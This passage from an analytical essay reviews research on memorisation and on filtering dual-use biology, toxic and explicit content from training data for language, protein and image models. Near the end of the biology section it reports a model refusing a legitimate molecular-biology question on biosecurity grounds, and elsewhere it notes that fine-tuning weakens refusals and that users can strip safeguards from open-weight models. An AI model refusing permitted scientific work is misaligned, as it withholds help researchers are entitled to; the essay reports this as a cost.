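The right-hand side contains $H(X_S \mid P)$, the uncertainty about the singletons that remains for someone who knows $P$. That person knows everything useful for prediction, so what remains is noise. The left-hand side is how much of this uncertainty disappears when that person also sees the model. The $o(1)$ term shrinks towards zero as the dataset and the strings grow, so the model contains almost all of the noise.

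To see why, imagine that Alice has a training example and Bob has the beginning of a new string from the same group. Alice may send Bob one message, which represents the trained model, and Bob uses it to predict his next bit. She doesn't know where his string stops, so he might need any bit of hers. For Bob to be right nearly every time her string contains the answer, her message has to include nearly all of her string. She can't leave out the flipped bits, because with a single copy she doesn't know which ones they are.

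If the reference strings have 1,000 bits, an average example is about 500 bits long. If one bit in ten flips, a nearly optimal model of such long strings has to retain roughly 235 bits of noise for each singleton, meaning an example that is the only one from its group. If there are as many groups as examples and all groups are equally common, about 37% of the examples are singletons.

The theorem doesn't prove that an attack could extract the information a model retains. Brown and colleagues tried such an attack on a second task, in which a model sorts strings of bits into clusters. Using only the outputs of simple classifiers, they reconstructed on average more than 97% of the singletons' bits.

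The theorem's proof requires that the learner can't distinguish useful details from irrelevant ones, so it doesn't establish that a language model must memorise phone numbers. Brown and colleagues point out that a learner given $P$ could ignore the training data. People know that a stranger's phone number is useless for nearly every task, and a developer can act on that by replacing phone numbers with fake ones before training, much as the EDPB suggests for names and email addresses.

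### More data, less memorisation

Brown and colleagues' bound depends on groups that appear only once in the training set. If there are $N$ equally common groups and the training set grows from $N$ examples to about $N \log N$, no group appears only once and the bound no longer applies.

Feldman and colleagues worked out how much a learner must memorise when it sees several examples from a cluster. Their learner sees $n$ members of a cluster, each with $d$ features, and then has to tell new members from random points. If the features follow a bell curve, any learner that does clearly better than chance has to retain on the order of $d/n$ bits of irrelevant detail, so going from one example to five cuts the minimum to about a fifth. For the clusters that Brown and colleagues studied, the minimum is roughly $d/2^{2n}$, and the same increase cuts it by a factor of about 256. In a third problem,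 with binary features, the minimum falls as $d/n$ at first and drops to almost nothing once $n$ exceeds about $\sqrt{d} \log d$.

More examples help because a new member of a cluster resembles each earlier one only faintly, and the resemblance is spread across all the features. A learner with one example has to keep most of its features to recognise new members, but a learner with several can average them to cancel some of the noise and then keep fewer features.

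Feldman and colleagues extended their result to datasets with many clusters. They showed that even when a typical cluster has several examples rather than a single one, an accurate model may have to memorise an amount of detail nearly proportional to the size of the whole dataset.

In the bell-curve problem, a model can memorise less without losing accuracy only if it is trained on more data, which conflicts with data minimisation. A developer who collected fewer examples from each group to protect privacy would end up with a model that had to retain more irrelevant detail about those examples to stay accurate.

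*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare features can also help a model handle new combinations of them. Two papers from 2026 study learners that see strings from an unknown formal language and must produce new valid ones. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) finds that each example such a learner can store reduces its uncertainty about the language. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) proves that, for some languages, a learner without exponentially large memory must miss or wrongly include exponentially many strings. These two results concern how much a learner must store, and they would hold regardless of where the strings came from.

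### From memorised examples to needed sources

The memorisation theorems apply to every recipe and any budget, but only for a fixed training set. In the notation for necessity, they allow any $A'$ but no substitute $S$. Replacing the 184 useful singletons in the numerical case with 184 other members of the same groups would leave accuracy unchanged, because the learner needs an example of each group but not a specific one. In the Slovene example, an accurate model may have to memorise a slang word that appears in only one contested post, but it could have learned the same word from a film subtitle.

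Even the need for some example of each group is partly an assumption. The numerical case gives every group a random label. Brown and colleagues assume that the groups are independent, which they call "a significant simplification" for language or images, though they expect weaker versions of their result to hold without this assumption. In real text, a model can often work out what an unfamiliar word means from context or related words, so it may not need to have seen the word before.

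Feldman and colleagues argue that the learning problems in their theorems arise in language models. They reason that predicting the next token is a form of classification, and that models represent passages with similar meanings as clusters of nearby points. Many of these clusters are rare. The argument is plausible, but it does not prove anything about an actual corpus. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, says it is unclear how far the theorems generalise to more typical datasets.

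None of the theorems is about a real category of data, such as personal data or copyrighted books. To apply them to Europeans' social media posts, Meta would have to show that the posts cover groups that no permitted substitute covers, and that those groups come up often enough in use to affect accuracy. It could investigate the first claim by searching the substitutes, and the second by running an ablation scored on real user queries.

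## Removing dual-use content and retraining

Some of the most careful published ablations remove dual-use content, which is material useful both for legitimate science and for causing serious harm. A paper on how a virus adapts to a new host, for example, could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. A company defending its training data wants to show that its model would be worse without it, whereas safety researchers hope the model will lose one dangerous capability and keep everything else. They therefore test the filtered model on a forget set, where it should do worse than the unfiltered model, and on a retain set, where it should do equally well.

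### Language models trained on less biology

O'Brien and colleagues started from 15,231 papers that experts had selected as close to bioweapons research. They used a language model to pick out technical terms from these papers, then pruned the terms to a list of 6,178. On a labelled mixture of papers and web pages, the list had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%.

They trained their models in two stages, first on 500 billion tokens of web pages and then on 50 billion tokens that were richer in academic papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. In each stage they could either remove everything the keyword list flagged or keep the flagged documents that the classifier labeled harmless. This gave them four filtered models to compare with an unfiltered one. Even the most elaborate filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

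The forget set came from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to bioweapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues used two harder versions. The first leaves out every question that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. The second hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model rates most probable. Guessing scores about 25% on either version.

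| First-stage filter | Second-stage filter | Biothreat test, options shown (%) | Biothreat test, options hidden (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
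| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

All four filtered models scored about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, and 34% to 37% when they were shown. The higher scores may not reflect retained knowledge, because a model can do better than chance on such questions by spotting patterns in how people write wrong answers. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false text about biology, which often raised their scores. The researchers suspect the false text made the models better at exploiting such patterns. The test with hidden options is therefore probably the better measure of the models' knowledge.

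The filtered models might also have done badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and one filtered model nearly 99,000 extra practice documents. Both gained about 2 points with the options shown, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points.

The general tests were MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and three tests of common sense and reading comprehension. Two of the averages in the table rose by more than a point after filtering, mostly because of LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. One filtered model scored 7 points higher than the unfiltered model on LAMBADA. Removing virology papers presumably doesn't make a model better at this task, so much of the gain may be chance. Without LAMBADA, all five averages are within a point of one another.

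Filtering may have slightly lowered MMLU scores. The two models with the keyword-only filter in the second stage scored about 1.7 points below the unfiltered model, while the other two filtered models scored 0.1 and 1.0 points below it. Removing harmless science late in training may have caused some of the loss. It is hard to be sure with only one model for each combination of filters, but training more would be expensive, since the project's pretraining already ran under a computing contract worth $476,000.

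The unfiltered model was also fairly weak. It scored 43% on the biothreat test with the options shown, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size but was trained on far more text, scored 65%. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped at a modest level of performance to save money for more filtering experiments. The size of the effect could be quite different in a model that scores 65% without filtering.

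To test whether the filtered models could still use facts they had not learned, the researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when given the abstract.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* in August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites both as evidence that filtering can lower performance in the targeted domain while largely preserving it elsewhere, and tests whether the same holds for models trained on protein sequences instead of text.

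### Protein models trained without viruses

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in letters that the developer has hidden. This teaches it patterns that help predict how a protein folds or which mutations will damage it.

Maiwald and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions trained models with the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 315 billion tokens. The full corpus had 49.5 million sequences from a public database.

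They used four nested filters to remove viral proteins. The narrowest removed proteins from virus families that infect humans, only 0.11% of the sequences. The next covered families that infect any eukaryote (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) and removed 0.26%. The third removed all viral proteins, 0.88%. The widest also removed proteins from other organisms that resemble viral ones, which brought the total to 4.77%, about four-fifths of it non-viral.

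The researchers then measured the models' loss, which is their error when filling in hidden amino acids. They also had the models rank mutations by how much harm they would do, and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. In this comparison, a score of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Finally, the researchers tested how well the models' internal signals predicted which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

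The table compares models trained without any viral proteins with unfiltered models of the same size.

| Parameters | Rise in loss on viral proteins | Change in mutation score on viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 in the loss means that the largest filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower than the unfiltered model. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any size, and the mutation score by less than 0.009. In the largest model, folding predictions became 2.8 percentage points less precise for viral proteins and 0.6 points more precise for non-viral proteins.

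Removing viral sequences from the training data had a larger effect on larger models. The two smallest models had learned too little about viral proteins for a filter to take much away, so testing only those would have suggested that viral sequences made no difference to predicting mutations. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On non-viral proteins, the two improved by almost exactly the same amount. Filtering has also had a larger effect in larger language models, including when developers remove single tokens instead of whole documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports.

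Longer training widened the gap too. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing all viruses raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.038 after 25,000 training steps and by 0.107 after 150,000. (These figures come from a different sample of proteins than the figures in the table.) The original ESM-2 trained for 500,000 steps, so the study may understate the gap that a full training run would produce.

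Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each size and corpus. Their statistical tests cover variation between proteins, not between seeds, so the exact figures could change with another training run. The overall pattern is probably not due to chance, though, because the increase in viral loss was larger at each successive model size.

The widest filter also removed the non-viral lookalikes, which raised the largest model's viral loss by a further 0.086, from 0.173 to about 0.26 above the unfiltered model's. The lookalikes had apparently been preventing about a third of the damage. When the researchers removed only some virus families from the 650-million-parameter model's training data, it got worse mainly on those families, which suggests that it had learned about each family largely from that family's own sequences rather than from those of other viruses.

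### One family accounts for most of the loss

Most of this effect comes from one family, Retroviridae, which includes HIV. It made up only about 3% of the viral sequences the researchers removed and 18% of those in the test. Yet in the largest model trained without viruses, it accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. The next-largest contributor, Picornaviridae, accounted for less than 7%.

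The fall in mutation scores was almost as uneven. Scores fell by an average of 0.342 in the six experiments on retroviral proteins, which account for more than half of the total fall across all 31 viral experiments. Retroviruses were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any decline. In the nine experiments on the family that includes influenza, scores fell by an average of 0.018.

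The most likely reason is that the unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins best. The largest one had a loss of 1.05 on them, against 1.64 for the next-best family. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 35% and 19% for the correct amino acid. Across families, filtering tended to do more harm where the larger unfiltered models had predicted well. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that larger ESM models improve unevenly across virus families.

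The small effect on influenza therefore doesn't show that a model could predict influenza proteins well without influenza data. The unfiltered model may never have learned to do it. The effect may also be small because of a step the researchers took to keep the test fair. They removed from every corpus, including the "unfiltered" one, any sequence at least 80% identical to a test protein or to one of 917 influenza A proteins. Both models trained without the most informative influenza sequences, so comparing them can't show what those sequences would have added.

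### What the removed data was needed for

Both experiments suggest that the removed data was needed for the capability it directly taught, and neither found a clear need for it in the other capabilities tested. The second finding is firmer because one successful model is enough to refute necessity, and the protein study has several. Maiwald and colleagues also set a margin of 0.02 for the change in loss on non-viral proteins and showed statistically that the actual change was smaller. O'Brien and colleagues report no such test, so removing the data could still have lowered general knowledge scores by a point or so.

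The evidence that the data was needed depends more on how the capability and its permitted substitutes are defined. Suppose that a language model has the capability if it scores at least 30% on the biothreat test with hidden options. The unfiltered model then has it and all four filtered models lack it, even though they trained on other text in place of the removed tokens. But this isn't evidence that the data was needed if a search tool is a permitted substitute. O'Brien and colleagues also didn't try to teach the same facts through permitted text, because they wanted the models not to learn them.

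For proteins, Maiwald and colleagues tested one permitted substitute for viral sequences. They trained a filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, and it regained part of its lost accuracy in ranking viral mutations. An unfiltered model with the same extra training still scored 0.091 higher. Viral sequences therefore clearly add accuracy beyond what the substitute provides, but whether a model needs them depends on how accurate its predictions have to be. The unchanged results on everything else could still be cited in favor of removing the sequences from the corpus.

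### What virology and medicine might lose

A filter aimed at weapons can also remove a lot of ordinary medical text. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged about 35 million of the 410 million web documents in their first training stage. For one extra model, they used the classifier with a 50% threshold to choose which documents to remove, and this removed only about 4 million. If that classifier was roughly right, almost nine in ten of the documents removed by keywords alone had little to do with bioweapons.

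The terms on the list make this plausible. A random sample includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly", "memory b cells", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells). A leaflet for people recovering from a bone marrow transplant could easily contain two of these, and the strictest filter removed any document that did.

The retain set could hardly have detected such a loss. O'Brien and colleagues kept high-school and college biology as a separate test but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the forget set. That made sense for their purpose, but harmless knowledge was most at risk in those two subjects. MMLU's clinical medicine exams did count towards a broader average over 53 subjects, but if four medical subjects had each fallen by 10 points, an equally weighted average would have dropped by only about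 0.75 points.

Reporting each subject separately would help, though single subjects have few questions. On a test of 150 questions, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a real loss of 5 points could be mistaken for chance. The unfiltered model, which scored 45% on MMLU, was also too weak to help a working virologist much, so filtering had little of that ability to remove.

A better retain set would consist of harmless tasks that depend on the kind of documents the filter removes. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes one such task. A molecular biologist asked several models how a chemical treatment removes human DNA from patient samples, which makes it easier to find an infection by sequencing, and graded their reports. Two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored 85%. Claude Opus 5.5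 refused on biosecurity grounds. That refusal came from a safeguard on the finished model, so it isn't evidence about missing training data. But the same question could be used to test what a filtered model has lost, since O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list includes "metagenomic next-generation sequencing", the technique these samples are used for. A filtered model might also be harder to work with than one that refuses, because it may give a wrong answer without the scientist realizing they should look elsewhere.

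The protein study did detect a loss of capability that matters to legitimate research, because its forget set consists of tasks that drug and vaccine developers care about. Predicting which mutations an HIV protein can tolerate, for instance, could help researchers anticipate drug resistance. Much of the loss also involved viruses that concern biosecurity officials relatively little. In the 650-million-parameter model trained without viruses, about 82% of the rise in loss came from human-infecting viruses that are not on the official control lists the researchers used, and less than 6% came from those that are. Part of this difference reflects how many proteins of each kind were in the test, but the average rise per protein was also larger for the unlisted viruses (0.361) than for listed ones other than influenza A (0.070) or for influenza A (0.008). These figures suggest that the filter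 would have hindered HIV researchers far more than anyone working on influenza. Maiwald and colleagues caution that none of their scores measures the ability to cause harm.

Developers could give some of the capability back to legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could connect the model to a database of dual-use papers only for people the company trusts. Later training on the removed data can also restore the capability, so a company could offer vetted biologists a separate version of the model trained on that data.

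### What developers do in practice

Filtering dual-use text is now an established practice. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, covers five current safeguards against the use of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: pretraining filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, had already included filtering in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) as a way to keep models from acquiring dangerous knowledge.

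It is much harder to find out what any particular company removes. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed or how they judged the result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company's filter resembles the broad keyword list or the much narrower classifier, which could have very different consequences for medicine.

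A company that runs its model on its own servers has less reason to filter broadly. A filter broad enough to make the model useless for weapons research might also make it much less useful to biologists and chemists. The company can instead train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, and adjust these safeguards without pretraining again. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on these safeguards, because users can remove them. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

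Specialised biology models are often open, and few have safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards in 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of specialised biology models. Two prominent exceptions are Evo 2, a genome model whose training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and ESM3-open, a protein model whose training data excluded a large set of viral proteins.

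Maiwald and colleagues report that their results closely resemble those of ESM3-open's developers, who found substantially worse predictions of mutations in viral proteins and little change for other proteins. They say nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without its filter. Evo 2 may do badly on human viruses because its developers left them out of the training data, or partly because viruses are hard for this kind of model to learn. Telling these explanations apart would require an unfiltered version.

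## Removing toxic and sexual content and retraining

Developers who filter out dual-use biology want a model that knows less about it. With toxic text (insults, threats, slurs and other abuse), they often want a model that doesn't write it but still recognises it, because online platforms use language models to moderate comments. Recognising toxic text and avoiding writing it are different capabilities, and a model could need toxic pretraining data for one and not the other. Some researchers argue that a model has to see a fair amount of abuse in pretraining to do either well.

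### Recognising toxic text

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on versions of two public corpora, C4 (a cleaned 2019 snapshot of the web) and the Pile (22 sources, including books, code and court filings). It was probably the largest published study of pretraining data choices at the time.

For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, from 0 to 1. They removed all documents scoring above a threshold and repeated this for several thresholds. For one more model, they removed the least toxic documents instead. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested how well it distinguished the two. To measure toxic generation, they gave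 the models prompts likely to elicit abuse or bias and scored the continuations with the same classifier.

The table shows their results for C4, as percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxicity detection | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
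| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Removing about a quarter of the corpus cut toxic generation by about a third but detection by less than 2%. Detection fell sharply only at the strictest threshold, 0.3, where the filter also removed documents that the classifier scored as more likely harmless than toxic. Those documents may have helped detection for reasons that have little to do with abuse. Most of the sharp drop came from two sets of messages that people had written to fool classifiers. On the harder set, accuracy was 84.2% without filtering, 81.9% with the 0.5 threshold and 75.6% with the 0.3 threshold.

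The filtered corpora were also smaller, which alone could have hurt detection. Size probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because a filter that kept documents resembling Wikipedia and books improved detection by about 2%, even though its strictest version removed more than half of C4. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per corpus, so any single difference of about a point could be due to chance. But detection got worse at each stricter threshold, and the same pattern appeared with the Pile.

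Every model in this comparison was eventually trained on toxic text, because the fine-tuning sets contained it. A labelled set of abusive messages can apparently replace most of what a model learns about detection from toxic web pages. A platform that needed 80% accuracy on the hardest test could do without the documents scored above 0.5.

### What else a toxicity filter removes

A toxicity filter also removes text that isn't toxic, and it affects some groups more than others. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter left only 22% of the documents. It raised the loss by 0.90 on the most toxic test documents and by 0.17 on the least toxic. Accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word test, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. A classifier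 using the model's internal signals also became slightly worse at detecting toxicity, with its F1 score (combining precision and recall) falling from 0.78 to 0.73.

Filtering raised the loss more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. It also raised the loss more on Wikipedia sentences about female actors than on those about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans. Welbl and colleagues attribute these gaps largely to biases in the classifier, which was more likely to rate tweets in African-American English as toxic. That dialect already made up only 0.07% of C4's documents.

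Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same problem with methods that detoxify a finished model, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. One method multiplied GPT-2's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. They attribute this to the labelled data. People who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as abusive, and a lot of real abuse targets minorities, so a classifier learns to associate words like "gay" and "Muslim" with toxicity. A pretraining filter built from the same labels would probably make the same mistakes, though Xu and colleagues didn't retrain a model on a filtered corpus.

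Keyword lists can be even cruder. The standard version of C4 excludes every document that contains a word from a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that the list was originally meant for a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes "sex", so it would remove a page of sex education. When Longpre and colleagues applied the list to an unfiltered version of C4, it removed 21% of the data and reduced detection by as much as the 0.5 threshold did, but it reduced toxic generation by only 25.6%. Filters for explicit content can also discard good writing. Books were the most profane and sexually explicit source in the Pile, but the quality classifier also rated them among the highest.

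A filtered model may handle African-American English badly because the filter mistakenly removed harmless tweets and web pages that a more precise filter would have kept. A developer therefore can't conclude from the poor performance that the model needed toxic text.

### Learning toxicity in order to suppress it

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct argument for keeping toxic text. It proposes that pretraining on more toxic text gives a model a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which makes toxic output easier to suppress after pretraining.

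A model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1. Suppose that the directions for toxicity and casual speech overlap by 0.8. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also pushes them 8 units away from casual speech. If the overlap is only 0.2, the side effect is 2 units.

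The researchers first trained tiny models that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and the gap closed as they added examples of the rare patterns. If the same is true of toxicity in a large model, removing nearly all toxic text would leave the concept entangled with more common ones.

They then tested this with Olmo-1B, a fully open language model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that 4chan made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus. The corpus therefore grew from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. They trained two models with different seeds on each mixture.

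Li and colleagues looked for the concept of toxicity inside the models by training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Each probe used one attention head, a small component that helps the model combine information from different parts of a text. The probes were on average 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than in the one trained without them. This gain is small, but the model trained with 4chan posts also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, and the researchers' method for suppressing toxicity uses only the heads with the most accurate probes.

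This method, inference-time intervention, changes a model's activations while it writes and leaves its parameters alone. Researchers first use probes to find the direction in each head that separates toxic from harmless text. They pick the heads with the most accurate probes (30 in this study) and shift those heads' activations away from toxicity as the model generates each token. In simplified form,

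$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the head's activation, $v$ the direction of toxicity and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. A stronger push suppresses more abuse but also disturbs more of what the model knows, which raises its loss.

The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan posts and data with 10% 4chan posts, the share that worked best with steering. Perspective API scored toxicity from 0 to 100. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts.

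| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the other model, as expected. With steering of the same strength, it was less toxic, but its loss also rose more, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar losses. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model was still much less toxic, scoring 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while the other model scored 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, this advantage disappeared, with the same two models scoring 14.3 and 13.3 respectively. On both sets, the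 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the other model with medium steering, and its loss was lower.

Results also varied with the post-training method. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 without 4chan data and 27.5 with 10% 4chan data. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the scores were nearly the same, at 39.3 and 37.6. Li and colleagues also attacked the steered models with automatically generated prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time without 4chan data and 38.5% with it, a difference of 15 prompts out of 200 that could easily be chance.

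The toxicity itself may not have been responsible. Unlike C4, 4chan consists of short, informal, conversational posts, and the models trained on it were given more text overall. Adding the same number of tokens from a well-moderated forum would have been a useful control. The comparison also started from an unusually clean corpus. Welbl and colleagues estimated that 0.6% of documents in C4 were toxic, compared with 4.3% in GPT-2's training data, so an ordinary web corpus might already contain much of the toxic text that a model can use.

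Even if the benefit is real, it depends on someone applying the steering. Users of an open-weight model could switch the steering off, which would leave them with a more abusive model than one trained on clean data.

### Rewriting toxic text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested a possible substitute for the original toxic text. They scored web documents for harmful content from 0 (safe) to 5, and had the language model Llama 3.1 8B rewrite those that scored 1 to 3. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into educational texts about the moral issues.

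The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures and post-trained them all to refuse harmful requests. At that point, a model trained on raw web text and one trained with their full method both resisted nearly all attacks. Because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

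The model trained on the raw corpus complied 38.8% of the time. The model trained only on documents scored 0 complied more often, at 43.8%, which supports the idea that a model has to see some harmful content to learn to avoid it (though filtered models have learned refusals well in other work). Adding the rewritten documents to the safe ones reduced the rate to 33.6%, adding the refusals reduced it to 25.1%, and adding the moral texts reduced it to 20.0%. The substitutes therefore led to considerably less compliance than the original documents did. Average scores on nine general benchmarks stayed between 42.7% and 43.5% throughout.

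Maini and colleagues got the rate down to about 8% with a method that does use the original unsafe passages. They scattered a special warning token through these passages during pretraining so the model would learn to associate it with unsafe text. When the model writes, a search procedure can then discard continuations likely to lead to the token. This method adds the passages, the warnings and a new way of generating text, so the improvement can't be credited to the passages alone.

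A newer method, described by Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Detoxification for LLM*, edits toxic text more closely. They prompted a language model to rewrite hate speech while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, and lowered the probability of words favoured by a second, small model they had trained on hate speech. They then generated several versions of each text and chose one with low toxicity and a meaning similar to the original.

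Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on the rewritten text reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 54% to 18%, for the kinds of hate speech the text covered. The model's score on the MMLU exam benchmark fell only from 31.8% to 30.8%, but its writing became more repetitive. The rewritten text is also meant to replace the original in pretraining, but these experiments only fine-tuned models already pretrained on ordinary corpora, so they can't show how a model would turn out if it had never seen the original text.

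A developer who claims to need abusive posts so that its model will avoid abuse should have to show that rewritten versions would not be enough. So far the evidence is against that claim, at least for refusing harmful requests. It is less clear whether rewriting is also less intrusive under European data protection law. Rewriting can keep insults and personal details out of the finished model, but the developer still has to collect and process the posts, and a rewritten post may still name the person it attacked. Longpre and colleagues found that toxic documents in the Pile were 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely as average to contain various kinds of personal information, though they found no such link in C4.

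Rewriting also depends on models that have learned from toxic text. Llama 3.1 was presumably pretrained on plenty of it, and Maini and colleagues trained one of their safety classifiers partly on 3,000 examples from 4chan. If text made with such models isn't a permitted substitute, neither experiment is evidence against the need for toxic data. But one existing rewriter could supply text for many new models, so this dependence is a weak reason for every developer to train on the original toxic text.

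Rewriting is a less promising substitute for recognising abuse. A model can't learn an obscure slur from text that no longer contains it, and Shao and colleagues report that their method removed many rare toxic words and non-standard spellings. Losing those spellings could also make the model worse at handling dialects. Fine-tuning on labelled examples, as Longpre and colleagues did, is a better alternative because a developer can choose the examples deliberately and needs far fewer of them than a web corpus contains.

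### Filtering explicit images

OpenAI's work on image generators shows how a developer can repair a side effect of filtering without restoring the removed data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from a dataset of hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI set the filters to favour recall because it reasoned that teaching a model something new later would be easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rules.

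To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the full and filtered datasets, using the same settings. The filtered model produced less explicit imagery, but it also showed fewer women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model already drew more men than women, and the filtered one drew men almost exclusively. This may have been because filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that its classifiers might be biased as well.

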